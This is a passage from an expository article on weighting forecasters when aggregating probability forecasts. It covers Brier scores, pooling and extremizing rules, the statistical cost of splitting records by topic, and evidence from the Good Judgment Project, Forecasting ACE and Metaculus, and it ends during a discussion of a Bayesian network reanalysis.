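# Weighting Forecasters by Past Accuracy or by Predicted Skill on the Question at Hand

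## What it means to weight forecasters

Forecast aggregation means combining several forecasts of the same event, from people or models, into one forecast called the aggregate. The oldest method is the plain average. In 1907 Francis Galton found that the average of a crowd's guesses was more accurate than the individual guesses. In 1961 the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed a more general method, the opinion pool, which can give some forecasters more weight than others. Researchers have looked for good weights ever since. *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a 2019 review by McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, reports that the more advanced schemes have improved marginally on equal weights.

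Forecasters differ in skill, so it seems wasteful to count a good one and a poor one the same. Suppose three forecasters are asked whether two neighbouring countries in Central Asia will sign a border treaty before the end of the year. Forecaster A gives a probability of 0.9, B gives 0.5 and C gives 0.6. Anyone combining these into one number must decide how much weight to give each forecaster, and that takes some measure of how good they are.

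### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the two countries sign, A scores 0.01, C 0.16 and B 0.25. If they don't sign, A scores 0.81, C 0.36 and B 0.25. Anyone who always says 0.5 always gets 0.25. Tournaments usually double the score, so that it runs from 0 to 2, as David Aldous notes in a simulation study of forecasting tournaments. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. All the scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

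Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Aldous writes out why. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster announces q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If the true chance is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.6, the expected Brier score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The 0.21 is unavoidable uncertainty and is the same for every forecaster, so only the 0.01 depends on the forecaster. Most of the difficulty with weights arises because the part of a score that reflects skill is often much smaller than the part that doesn't.

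An average Brier score also mixes two abilities. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. MacKay works through the standard decomposition. Suppose half the events happen. A forecaster says 0.8 on half the questions, and 90% of those events occur. On the rest the forecaster says 0.2, and 10% of those events occur. Always saying 0.5 would score 0.25. Discrimination lowers this by 0.16, because each group's frequency is 0.4 from the overall half and 0.4² = 0.16. Imperfect calibration adds 0.01, because each forecast misses its group's frequency by 0.1 and 0.1² = 0.01. The forecaster's average Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.10.

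Raw scores are a bad basis for comparing people who answered different questions. On an open forecasting site users pick their own, and could get a low Brier score just by picking easy ones, which is the reason for standardizing given in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020). A standardized score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question:

standardized score = (average score on the question − forecaster's score) / standard deviation of scores on the question

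If the treaty goes through, the three scores average 0.14 with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so A gets +1.3, C −0.2 and B −1.1. Because the correction compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question, a forecaster who sticks to questions that attract strong rivals will look worse than an equally good one who doesn't.

This version, in which higher is better, comes from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They applied it to the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Questions stayed open for weeks or months and people could revise their forecasts, so the researchers scored each person daily. For the days before a person's first forecast, they used the median score of the other participants.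 They then averaged each person's daily scores over the life of the question and standardized the averages.

Forecaster-level accuracy is how good someone tends to be, measured by averaging these standardized scores over a season for people with at least ten questions. Forecast-level accuracy is the accuracy of one forecast on one question. Karvetski and colleagues measure it by subtracting the forecast's Brier score from that of a small crowd, the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by different people. Fixed weights require only forecaster-level accuracy, while weights that change with the question are meant to predict something closer to forecast-level accuracy, which luck affects much more because it is measured from a single outcome.

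### Turning several probabilities into one

The weighted average of probabilities, or linear pool, is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, A, B and C give (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.67.

Averaging comes with a guarantee. The Brier score of the averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores, a consequence of the fact that squared error is a convex (upward-curving) function. Both MacKay and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) derive it from Jensen's inequality. For the Brier score there is an exact version:

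Brier score of the aggregate = weighted average of the individual Brier scores − weighted variance of the forecasts

The forecasts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.029. If the treaty goes through, the individual scores average 0.140 and the aggregate's score is 0.111. If it falls through, they are 0.473 and 0.444. The difference equals the variance both times, because it depends only on how far the forecasters disagree and not on which of them is right.

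When two forecasts of a quantity fall on either side of the truth, their errors partly cancel in the average. If the truth is 50 and two experts say 40 and 70, their average, 55, is off by 5, while the experts' own errors average 15. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, call this "bracketing", a term they take from Larrick and Soll. Probabilities for a yes/no event can never bracket the outcome, which is always 0 or 1, so the gain from averaging them comes entirely from the curvature of the squared error.

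Averaging can also take place on another scale. The log-odds of a probability are

ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. The weighted average of log-odds applies the weights to these numbers and converts the result back to a probability. For the three forecasters it gives 0.70, a little above the plain average. The difference grows when most forecasters are confident and agree. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* has a case with five runs of a model, four of which say 0.95 while the fifth fails and defaults to 0.5. The plain average drops about 9 points, to 0.86, and the log-odds average only about 4, to 0.91. The scale breaks down at the ends, though. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and swamps everyone else.

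The median, the middle forecast, is 0.60 in the treaty case. It would still be 0.60 if A had said 0.99, which makes it robust, but with only three people, taking the median just means using C's forecast.

Finally, whoever combines the forecasts can push the result away from 0.5. This is extremizing, and the usual formula, from Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is

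t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a. With a = 2, an average of 0.67 becomes 0.80. The table has all the results for the treaty question.

| Rule | Aggregate | Brier score if the treaty is signed | Brier score if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of probabilities | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
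| Average, extremized with a = 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Baron and colleagues first suspected that averages need extremizing because the probability scale has ends. If the best possible forecast is 0.99, an individual's error can be large only in the downward direction, so random error pulls the mean toward 0.5. That shouldn't affect the median, but to their surprise extremizing improved the median too. Their second explanation is that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. Someone who says 0.6 might be much surer after seeing what everyone else has seen, and the group as a whole already has that information. In other data they found that the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the individual forecasts were much too extreme to begin with.

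How far to push the aggregate beyond the average forecast depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two experts saw the same flip, the right aggregate is still 2/3. If they saw different flips that both landed heads, the right aggregate is 3/4, which is higher than any average of their forecasts.

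The right aggregate depends on what the forecasts are based on as well as on how they are weighted. Suppose A says 0.9 and B says 0.5. If B says 0.5 after studying the case, the aggregate should fall below 0.9. If B says 0.5 only for lack of information, it shouldn't. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when exactly one of the sources applies to the case and nobody knows which. When the sources hold independent evidence and started from the same even prior, multiplying their odds is correct. A's odds of 9 to 1 times B's 1 to 1 are still 9 to 1, so the aggregate stays at 0.9.

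### Three ways to set the weights

Equal weights need no data, but every other scheme needs some evidence of skill. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between one-size-fits-all techniques, such as simple averaging, and customized ones that require past performance data.

A past-accuracy weight is a single number for each forecaster, calculated from earlier scores and applied to every new question. A simple method is to weight each forecaster by the inverse of their average Brier score, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. More sophisticated methods include weighting forecasters by how much the crowd's accuracy falls without them. A question-specific weight depends on the skill a forecaster is likely to have on each question, which could be estimated from their record on the same subject or region, or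 from something about the forecast itself.

Suppose C drops out, and A and B both have an overall average Brier score of 0.20. Half of their past questions were about Central Asia. A averages 0.10 on those and B averages 0.30, and on the rest the scores are reversed. Weighting by past accuracy gives A and B equal weights, so the aggregate is 0.70. Weights inverse to the regional scores are 1/0.10 = 10 for A and 1/0.30 = 3.33 for B, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The aggregate is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80.

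If the treaty goes through, 0.70 scores 0.09 and 0.80 scores 0.04. If it doesn't, 0.70 scores 0.49 and 0.80 scores 0.64. The regional weights do better in expectation only if the true chance is above 0.75, the midpoint between the two forecasts. One outcome is therefore very weak evidence of whether the regional weights were a good idea. The case for them depends on A really being better on Central Asia, and the evidence for that is the two regional averages.

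### What it costs to split a record

The 0.10 and 0.30 are invented, and the gap between them is far wider than most real ones. MacKay reports on the prediction tournaments that York's mathematics department runs for football championships. In 2010 MacKay won by an average of 0.002 over 64 matches. In the two tournaments scored this way, less than 0.01 separated first place from third.

Take a more realistic pair, who truly differ by 0.02 in average Brier score. On any single question the difference between their scores bounces around a good deal, say with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over N questions that both of them answer, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√N. For the true gap to reach two standard errors,

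0.02 = 2 × 0.2/√N, so √N = 20 and N = 400

These figures are illustrative, but 0.2 is about right for people who tend to disagree by 20 percentage points. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically lie δ apart, the standard deviation of the difference in their average scores is at most δ/√N. With 100 shared questions, the true gap equals one standard error, and the worse forecaster comes out ahead about 16% of the time. With 400, the true gap equals two standard errors, but the observed gap exceeds that only about half the time, because luck raises it as often as it lowers it.

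A simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave similar results. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compares a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with forecasters whose predictions include random noise, across a thousand replications. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. The simulation assumes independent questions, but real questions often depend on the same events, so they provide less information than their number suggests.

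Splitting the record by topic raises the requirement from 400 questions in total to 400 per topic, or 1,600 for four regions and 4,000 for ten subjects. The whole four-season tournament that Karvetski and colleagues drew on had 498 closed questions, and many forecasters took part in only one season. Showing that someone's edge is specific to the topic takes even more questions, because it means estimating the gap on the topic minus the gap elsewhere, and the errors in both add up. Detecting a difference of 0.02 between the two gaps takes about 800 questions on the topic and about 800 elsewhere.

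Whether to split a forecaster's record by topic depends on transfer, the degree to which accuracy on one kind of question predicts accuracy on another. If skill transfers well, the overall record is the better guide even to a narrow topic, because it rests on many more questions. If it transfers badly, the overall record gives a precise estimate of the forecaster's average skill but is a poor guide to their skill on the topic.

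It is reasonable to give forecaster A more weight than forecaster B before A's lead reaches two standard errors. A commenter on the Metaculus post asked whether a difference matters if it is too small to detect with 100 questions, and its author replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter. A sensible compromise is to start from each forecaster's overall record and move toward their topic record only as topic questions accumulate. This limits the damage from noise, but with thirty questions per topic the weights will barely differ from past-accuracy weights, and most of the promised benefit will be lost.

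### Testing weights on new questions

The weights that score best on a set of resolved questions can't do worse than equal weights on those questions, because equal weights are one of the options. This is true even if every forecaster is equally skilled. For example, if twenty equally skilled forecasters each answer 25 questions, and noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, the standard error of each forecaster's average is 0.04. The luckiest of the twenty will typically look about 0.075 better than the group, but their expected advantage on the next 25 questions is zero.

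The weights therefore need an out-of-sample test, which scores them only on questions that were not used to set them. The same applies to every other choice, including the pooling formula and the value of a. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes the usual empirical approach as trying several techniques on events with known outcomes and keeping the one that does best, but that technique's score is partly due to luck. Later questions make a better test than a random selection, because forecasts from the same months are affected by the same unexpected events. Karvetski and colleagues used later questions in one of their tests, fitting their model on the first three seasons and applying it to the fourth.

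Much of the older literature did not evaluate forecasts with a formal metric. Only 22 of the 53 articles that McAndrew and colleagues examined did so. Some of the articles dealt with events hundreds of years away.

A weighted aggregate should also be compared with an equal-weight average that has been extremized. If confident forecasters tend to get higher weights, the weighted aggregate may beat a plain average just by being more extreme. In the treaty example, the regional weights moved the aggregate from 0.70 to 0.80, but extremizing the equal-weight average with a = 1.64 also gives 0.80, without any knowledge of who is good at Central Asia.

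### Why a weaker forecaster can still help

The weights so far reward only accuracy, but the Brier score of an averaged forecast also depends on how much the forecasters disagree. For the two forecasters whose scores differ by 0.02, the average of their scores is 0.01 worse than the better one's. The variance discount for two equally weighted forecasts is a quarter of their squared distance. If their probabilities typically lie 0.2 apart, the discount is 0.2²/4 = 0.01, so the plain average is exactly as accurate as the better forecaster, and it doesn't require 400 questions to identify which one that is. If their probabilities typically lie 0.3 apart, the discount is 0.0225 and the plain average beats both forecasters.

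An equal-weight average of two forecasters beats the better one whenever the mean squared distance between their forecasts is more than twice the gap in their scores. The best possible weights do better still, and they depend on how correlated the two forecasters' errors are as well as on their accuracy. But the gain over equal weights can be tiny. For the pair who lie 0.2 apart, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the gain is 0.0025, which badly estimated weights could easily wipe out.

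Petropoulos and colleagues note that as a crowd becomes more diverse, the average of its probability forecasts becomes more underconfident, which is one more reason to extremize the average.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 language-model configurations into 16 groups that had answered the same forecasting questions. They then combined pairs of weaker models, using weights set on separate training data. In 11 groups, some pair matched or beat the strongest single model, and in all 16, some pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. With 1,121 pairs in total, about 70 per group, a few would do well by luck. It is also harder to identify a good pair before the questions resolve than to know that one exists.

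## Past-accuracy weights in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, is a well-studied case of weighting forecasters by past accuracy. IARPA funded it to find better ways to collect and combine forecasts of world events. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, five university groups competed on 500 questions, such as whether a leader would stay in power or which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola. Half of the questions stayed open for more than 82 days.

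### Who forecast, and who became a superforecaster

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited forecasters through email lists, professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations and word of mouth, and required a bachelor's degree. More than 80% of the recruits were men, and the average age was 36. Before forecasting, they spent about two hours on psychological and political-knowledge tests and about an hour on training. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a gift certificate for $150 or $250. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, and found that they had higher intelligence and political knowledge than the general population. The results therefore come from educated volunteers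 with a strong interest in world events.

The project ran a prediction poll and a prediction market side by side. In the poll, people stated a probability, changed it whenever they liked, and got a Brier score when the question resolved. In the market, they used imaginary money to trade contracts that paid $100 if the event happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of $30 amounted to a forecast of 30%. Some poll forecasters worked alone, and others worked in teams that could share information.

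At the end of each nine-month season, the top 2% of forecasters in each condition became "superforecasters". Poll forecasters were ranked by average Brier score and market forecasters by earnings. A poll forecaster who skipped a question received the average score of the others on it, so nobody could climb the ranking by answering only easy questions. Superforecasters then worked mostly in their own teams and kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to return to the ordinary crowd. Promotion is a crude past-accuracy weight of 1 for the top 2% and 0 for everyone else. It seems to have worked, as Penn Today reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%.

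### From individual forecasts to the aggregate

For the other 98%, the project used graded weights. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared markets with polls over two seasons, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. They combined the poll forecasts by favouring recent ones, weighting people by past performance, and recalibrating the result. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, rebuilt this aggregate and wrote out the formulas. The weighted average is

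P = Σ dᵢwᵢpᵢ / Σ dᵢwᵢ

where pᵢ is a forecast, dᵢ depends on how recent it is and wᵢ depends on who made it. In Martin's version, dᵢ is 1 for the most recent 72% of forecasts on the question and 0 for the rest. Old forecasts need to go because a probability from two months ago leaves out two months of news.

The weight for the person is

w = c^γ × f^δ

Here c is an accuracy score based on the forecaster's average standardized Brier score on all the questions that had resolved by then, and f is a score based on how many times the person has forecast this question. The exponents determine how steeply weight rises with each score. If γ is 0, accuracy makes no difference, and if γ is 2, a forecaster with twice the accuracy score gets four times the weight. Martin rescales both scores to run from 0.1 to 1 and sets both exponents to 1, so the least accurate forecaster gets a tenth of the weight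 of the most accurate one who updates equally often. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (2020) uses a simpler version as a baseline, with accuracy weights equal to the inverse of each person's average Brier score.

The formula includes updating because accurate forecasters tend to revise often and in small steps. Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the project, explains in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the team used update frequency to judge who would do best on a given question. That makes f a question-specific weight. The project weighted forecasters mostly by past accuracy, but those who neglected a question lost influence on it, however good their record.

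The last step is recalibration, with the extremizing formula from Baron and colleagues. Martin uses a = 1.5. Take the treaty question again, and suppose all three forecasts are recent. A has an accuracy score of 1.0 and an updating score of 0.5, B has 0.4 and 1.0, and C has 0.2 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so

P = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.71

In this example, recalibration raises the weighted average by 0.08, from 0.71 to 0.79. With equal weights, the average would be 0.67 before recalibration and 0.74 after, so the weights raise the final forecast by 0.05.

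The project re-estimated its settings before each season from all the earlier seasons. It set the recency cutoff first, then the weights, then a. For season 4, the estimates for ordinary teams kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts, while those for superforecasters kept 73%, probably because superforecasters revised so often that fewer of their forecasts were out of date. The value of a was 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. The accuracy weight of the best forecaster in the ordinary teams was about 16 times that of the median one. By season 4 the formula also included time spent on the platform and scores on the psychological tests, but everything apart from accuracy was secondary.

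### What the weighting gained

Season 4, which had 136 resolved questions, is a good out-of-sample test because the project had fixed every setting using seasons 1 to 3. The table uses the 0-to-1 scale, so its scores are half those Atanasov and colleagues published.

| Season 4 crowd | Plain average | Full weighted aggregate | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary forecasters in teams (430 people) | 0.114 | 0.102 | 11% |
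| Superforecasters in teams (139 people) | 0.083 | 0.078 | 6% |

These figures reflect the combined effect of recency, weights and recalibration. Recalibration alone might account for most of the whole procedure's 6% gain on the superforecasters' polls. In the superforecasters' market, extremizing prices with a = 1.32, without reweighting traders, lowered the Brier score from 0.087 to 0.081, a gain of 7%. This comparison is only suggestive, since market prices and averaged forecasts may not be equally underconfident.

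Choosing the right people mattered more than weighting them. A plain average of the superforecasters scored 0.083, well ahead of the full weighted aggregate of three times as many ordinary forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues also drew ten random pairs of superforecaster teams, each pair with about 24 to 28 people, and every pair beat the full ordinary crowd with its optimized weights. The two crowds were about equally well calibrated, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from discrimination. Extremizing can repair poor calibration, but no adjustment to the aggregate can add discrimination that the forecasts lack.

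However, the crowds differed in more than selection. Superforecasters worked with other superforecasters, and on average answered more than 70% of the questions and made more than five forecasts on each. Some of their lead must come from effort and teamwork, which weighting the same people's forecasts afterward could not have produced.

Earlier seasons showed larger gains. *Research summary prediction polling*, a blog post on the project's papers, reports that the aggregation algorithm improved on an unweighted average by 35%, compared with 10% each for training and teamwork. The gain was probably smaller in season 4 because team members had already discussed the questions and the plain average used everyone's latest forecast. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the polls in both seasons, but the team polls beat the market once the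 researchers applied all three steps. Their lead was largest at the start of long questions.

### How far skill persists

Past-accuracy weights work only if forecasters who did well before continue to do well. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, review the evidence and reanalyse the project's data. Among 515 forecasters, accuracy on one random half of a person's questions had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on the other half. Atanasov and colleagues found much lower correlations between percentile ranks in consecutive seasons.

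| Comparison | Forecasters | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random halves of each person's questions | 515 | 0.75 |
| Polls, season 2 to season 3 | 412 | 0.37 |
| Polls, season 3 to season 4 | 244 | 0.44 |
| Markets, season 2 to season 3 | 237 | 0.25 |
| Markets, season 3 to season 4 | 508 | 0.18 |

The first row differs from the rest partly because random halves come from the same months, so a person's effort, team and free time are much the same in both. Luck can also affect both halves. If a forecaster guesses right about a crisis and three questions depend on it, those questions will often be split between the halves. A new season has new events, and some people lose interest. The season figures also leave out everyone who became a superforecaster or dropped out, and removing the best people lowers the correlation. So 0.75 is too optimistic as a guide to next year's performance,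 while 0.37 and 0.44 somewhat understate how much skill persists in the whole crowd.

Market ranks persist less because earnings are noisier than Brier scores. One huge bet can decide a trader's season, whereas the Brier score on any one question has a fixed maximum. Atanasov and colleagues expected superforecasters from the markets to do worse than those from the polls when both groups later forecast in polls, because skill at trading may not fully carry over to estimating probabilities. They found no significant difference, but only 21 of those forecasters had just qualified through the markets, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gap.

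Across all the poll seasons, the correlation between forecasters' percentile ranks in one season and the next was 0.38, so a forecaster at the 90th percentile one season should land on average near the 65th the next (50 + 0.38 × 40 ≈ 65). For market traders, the correlation was 0.20, so a trader at the 90th percentile should land on average near the 58th. Most of an outstanding season is luck or circumstance that won't recur, but the rest is still useful for weighting hundreds of people.

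IARPA's follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2017 and had three research groups combine human forecasts with machine models. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied one group's forecasters. The corresponding correlations were 0.36 and 0.54. These are respectable given how few questions many of the forecasters answered. In the first season, the 326 people who made at least five forecasts answered an average of 14 of the 188 questions. IARPA assigned participants to the groups at random, so no group could do well just by recruiting better people.

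### Weighting by contribution to the crowd

A forecaster's record can look good because the questions were easy, or because they said what everyone else said. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose measuring what each person adds. They compute the crowd's score on each resolved question with and without that person, and average the differences:

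contribution of j = average over j's questions of (crowd's Brier score without j − crowd's Brier score with j)

A positive contribution means the crowd was more accurate with the person in it. In the treaty example, the plain average scores 0.111 if the treaty goes through. Without A, the average would be 0.55 and would score 0.203, so A's contribution is +0.09. B's is −0.05 and C's is −0.02. If the treaty falls through, A's contribution is −0.14, B's is +0.12 and C's is +0.05. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

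A little algebra shows what earns a high contribution. In a crowd of n people whose average forecast is m, removing person j changes the crowd's score by approximately

2(m − o)(m − pⱼ) / (n − 1)

This is positive when j's forecast was on the same side of the crowd's forecast as the truth. It is largest when the crowd was badly wrong and j's forecast was far from the crowd's on that side. A forecaster who repeats the average forecast contributes nothing, however accurate the average is.

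Budescu and Chen tested the method on Forecasting ACE, a volunteer site where 1,233 people forecast 104 events. They restricted the main comparison to the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, and set the weights for each event using data from all the other events. The scores below have been converted to the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

| Rule | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
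| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 0.135 |
| Equal weights, all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weights from past scores, best 220 people | 0.199 |
| Weights from past scores, all 420 | 0.227 |

Contribution weights cut the error by 28% compared with equal weights, and more than half of that came from dropping the negative contributors. Ordinary past-accuracy weights did worse than equal weights, and not much better than forecasting 0.5 every time. Budescu and Chen argue that forecasters' errors are highly correlated, so nearly everyone scores well on some events and badly on others, and the raw scores barely separate good forecasters from bad. Another reason is probably that people chose which events to forecast and the scores were not standardized, so the weights may have favoured people who picked easy questions.

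Leaving out one event at a time means that some weights came from later events. Budescu and Chen therefore also forecast 90 new events in order, updating the weights each time a question resolved. The weighted aggregate improved on equal weights by 39% and was better on 71 of the 90 events. This is strong evidence that forecasters' contributions carry over to new questions.

Budescu and Chen's result is weaker evidence that their method finds expertise. When the plain average is too cautious, a forecaster who is bolder than the crowd will usually pull it toward the correct answer, and so receive a positive contribution score without any special knowledge. They compared their method with a plain average but not with an extremized one.

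They also computed separate weights for each subject. On the new events, these beat equal weights by 54% on military questions, 53% on politics, 30% on policy and 15% on business, but did 10% worse on the economy, which had only 16 events. These results don't show whether splitting the record by subject helps, because that would require comparing the subject weights with the general contribution weights on the same events.

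A second dataset allows a small test of whether skill transfers between topics. Budescu and Chen applied the method to 13 years of euro-area forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. It reduced the error on inflation by 7% and on GDP growth by 2%. About 27% of the forecasters were positive contributors on both, 32% on neither, and 41% on only one. If the two were unrelated, about half would have been positive on only one, so skill at forecasting inflation was only very weakly related to skill at forecasting GDP. But the forecasters as a group did worse on GDP than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, so there may have been hardly any GDP expertise to transfer.

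Skill also changed over time. Among 76 forecasters who made at least ten inflation predictions, 15 were worse than the equal-probability baseline overall but still contributed positively most of the time. Some of them started badly and improved, while others started well and got worse, so a single weight for the whole period would suit neither group.

### Allowing for how much each question reveals

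Standardized scores correct for difficulty, but they treat every question as equally informative about skill. Item response theory, which testing companies use to score exams such as the SAT, drops that assumption. In its basic form, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's skill, b is the item's difficulty and s is how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. Take two people with skills of +1 and −1 and an item of difficulty 0. If s = 2, their chances of a correct answer are 88% and 12%, so the answer reveals a lot about who is who. If s = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, and the answer reveals much less. The model estimates skills, difficulties and sharpness together from everyone's answers, and the sharper items then count for more in each person's skill estimate.

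Forecasts are not simply right or wrong, so researchers use a transformed Brier score in place of the correct answer. They subtract the Brier score from one and find the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the distribution below it. A Brier score of 0.01 becomes 2.33, and 0.25 becomes 0.67. The transformation spreads out the scores crowded near zero, which brings the distribution closer to a bell curve.

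The model can also allow for timing. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, average accuracy improved steadily as the deadline approached, since the possible outcomes narrow and information accumulates. Someone who always forecasts in the last week will therefore look better than an equally skilled person who forecasts two months ahead. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu included timing in their model and found that the model assessed skill better than simpler scores did. Earlier studies had fitted such models only to the Good Judgment Project questions with especially many responses. Himmelstein and colleagues used all 188 questions of their first season, which is closer to the data a forecasting platform would have.

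The model still gives each forecaster a single number. How sharply a question separates good forecasters from poor ones can be estimated only after many people have answered it and it has resolved, so the model improves the estimate of general skill but does not predict who will do well on the next question.

### When a record beats a test

New forecasters have no record, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Psychological tests can serve as a substitute. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu gave recruits tests of intelligence, thinking style and knowledge that took 51 minutes on average. They compared predictions from these tests with predictions from past accuracy at different points in the tournament. The tests were useful while records were short, but past accuracy became the better predictor as more questions resolved.

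The number of questions this takes depends on how noisy the records are. Suppose k is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between people's average scores. If skill doesn't change, the correlation between a record of n questions and true skill is

√(n / (n + k))

and two separate records of n questions have a correlation of n / (n + k). If people answer 60 questions a season and the correlation between seasons is 0.4, then k is 90. A test that has a correlation of 0.4 with true skill is then as good as a record of about 17 questions, and a test with a correlation of 0.5 is as good as a record of 30. The 60 questions and the test correlations are assumptions, but the answer agrees with Atanasov's experience. In Scientific American, Atanasov writes that about twenty questions were enough for the project to start giving better forecasters more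 weight.

Twenty questions is far fewer than the 400 it took to separate two forecasters whose true scores differ by 0.02. But the weights only have to order forecasters correctly more often than not across a large crowd, where the best and worst people differ by much more than 0.02. Karvetski and colleagues compared several signals of quality on the project's data and still found past accuracy to be the dominant one at the forecaster level.

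### Past best forecasters on Metaculus

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast whichever questions they like. An employee of the site tested whether a few people with good records could beat the whole crowd. For each yes/no question, the employee ranked users by the reputation they had before it opened. Reputation is an average of past performance relative to other users, and newcomers start at −0.5. The employee then compared the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 users with everyone else and with the full crowd, combining each group's forecasts with a median that gave more weight to recent ones.

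The best five forecasters did worse than the rest of the crowd, whatever its size. The best ten beat the rest on questions with few forecasters but lost on questions with many. Groups of the best 20 or more reliably beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but above 200 the rest did better on average than top groups of any size. The best forecasters almost always did worse than the full crowd, which included them. Dropping the people with the lowest reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate, which surprised the employee. The analysis covered 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 with at least 200 and 27 with at least 600, so the results for the largest crowds are shaky.

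This looks like the opposite of the superforecaster result, but the two groups were very different. The project's superforecasters worked together and kept revising their forecasts, though they had made no commitment to do so either. On Metaculus, the ten people with the best reputations may each have forecast once, months ago. A commenter suggested that the whole result could come from the median giving more weight to recent forecasts, because a big crowd always includes somebody who has just read the news. Reputation also partly measures participation, so filtering by it may mostly have removed newcomers instead of bad forecasters. Another commenter pointed out that cost matters too, since the choice in practice may be between five excellent people who charge $200 an hour and 200 strangers who forecast for almost nothing.

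Metaculus also had its own formula, which weighted users by past performance and extremized the result. It beat the plain crowd median in most comparisons, although its advantage may have been smaller on questions with many forecasters. Graded weights have an advantage over picking the top ten because they keep everyone else's information. But since the formula also extremized, its success does not show how much the weights contributed.

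### A re-analysis with Bayesian networks

Martin used the Good Judgment Project's data to test whether machine learning could improve on the weighted aggregate. An earlier study by Shinitzky and colleagues found that logistic regression worked best among several standard methods, but it had only 153 participants and 10 questions. Martin had 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 yes/no questions. Martin's alternative to regression was a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Unlike logistic regression, these networks don't assume straight-line relationships.

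The models predicted whether an event would happen from up to four facts about a single forecast: its value, its distance from the weighted aggregate, the number of days before the question closed, and the forecaster's average standardized score. Martin tested them on questions that were not in the training data and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a forecast on an event that happened above a forecast on one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

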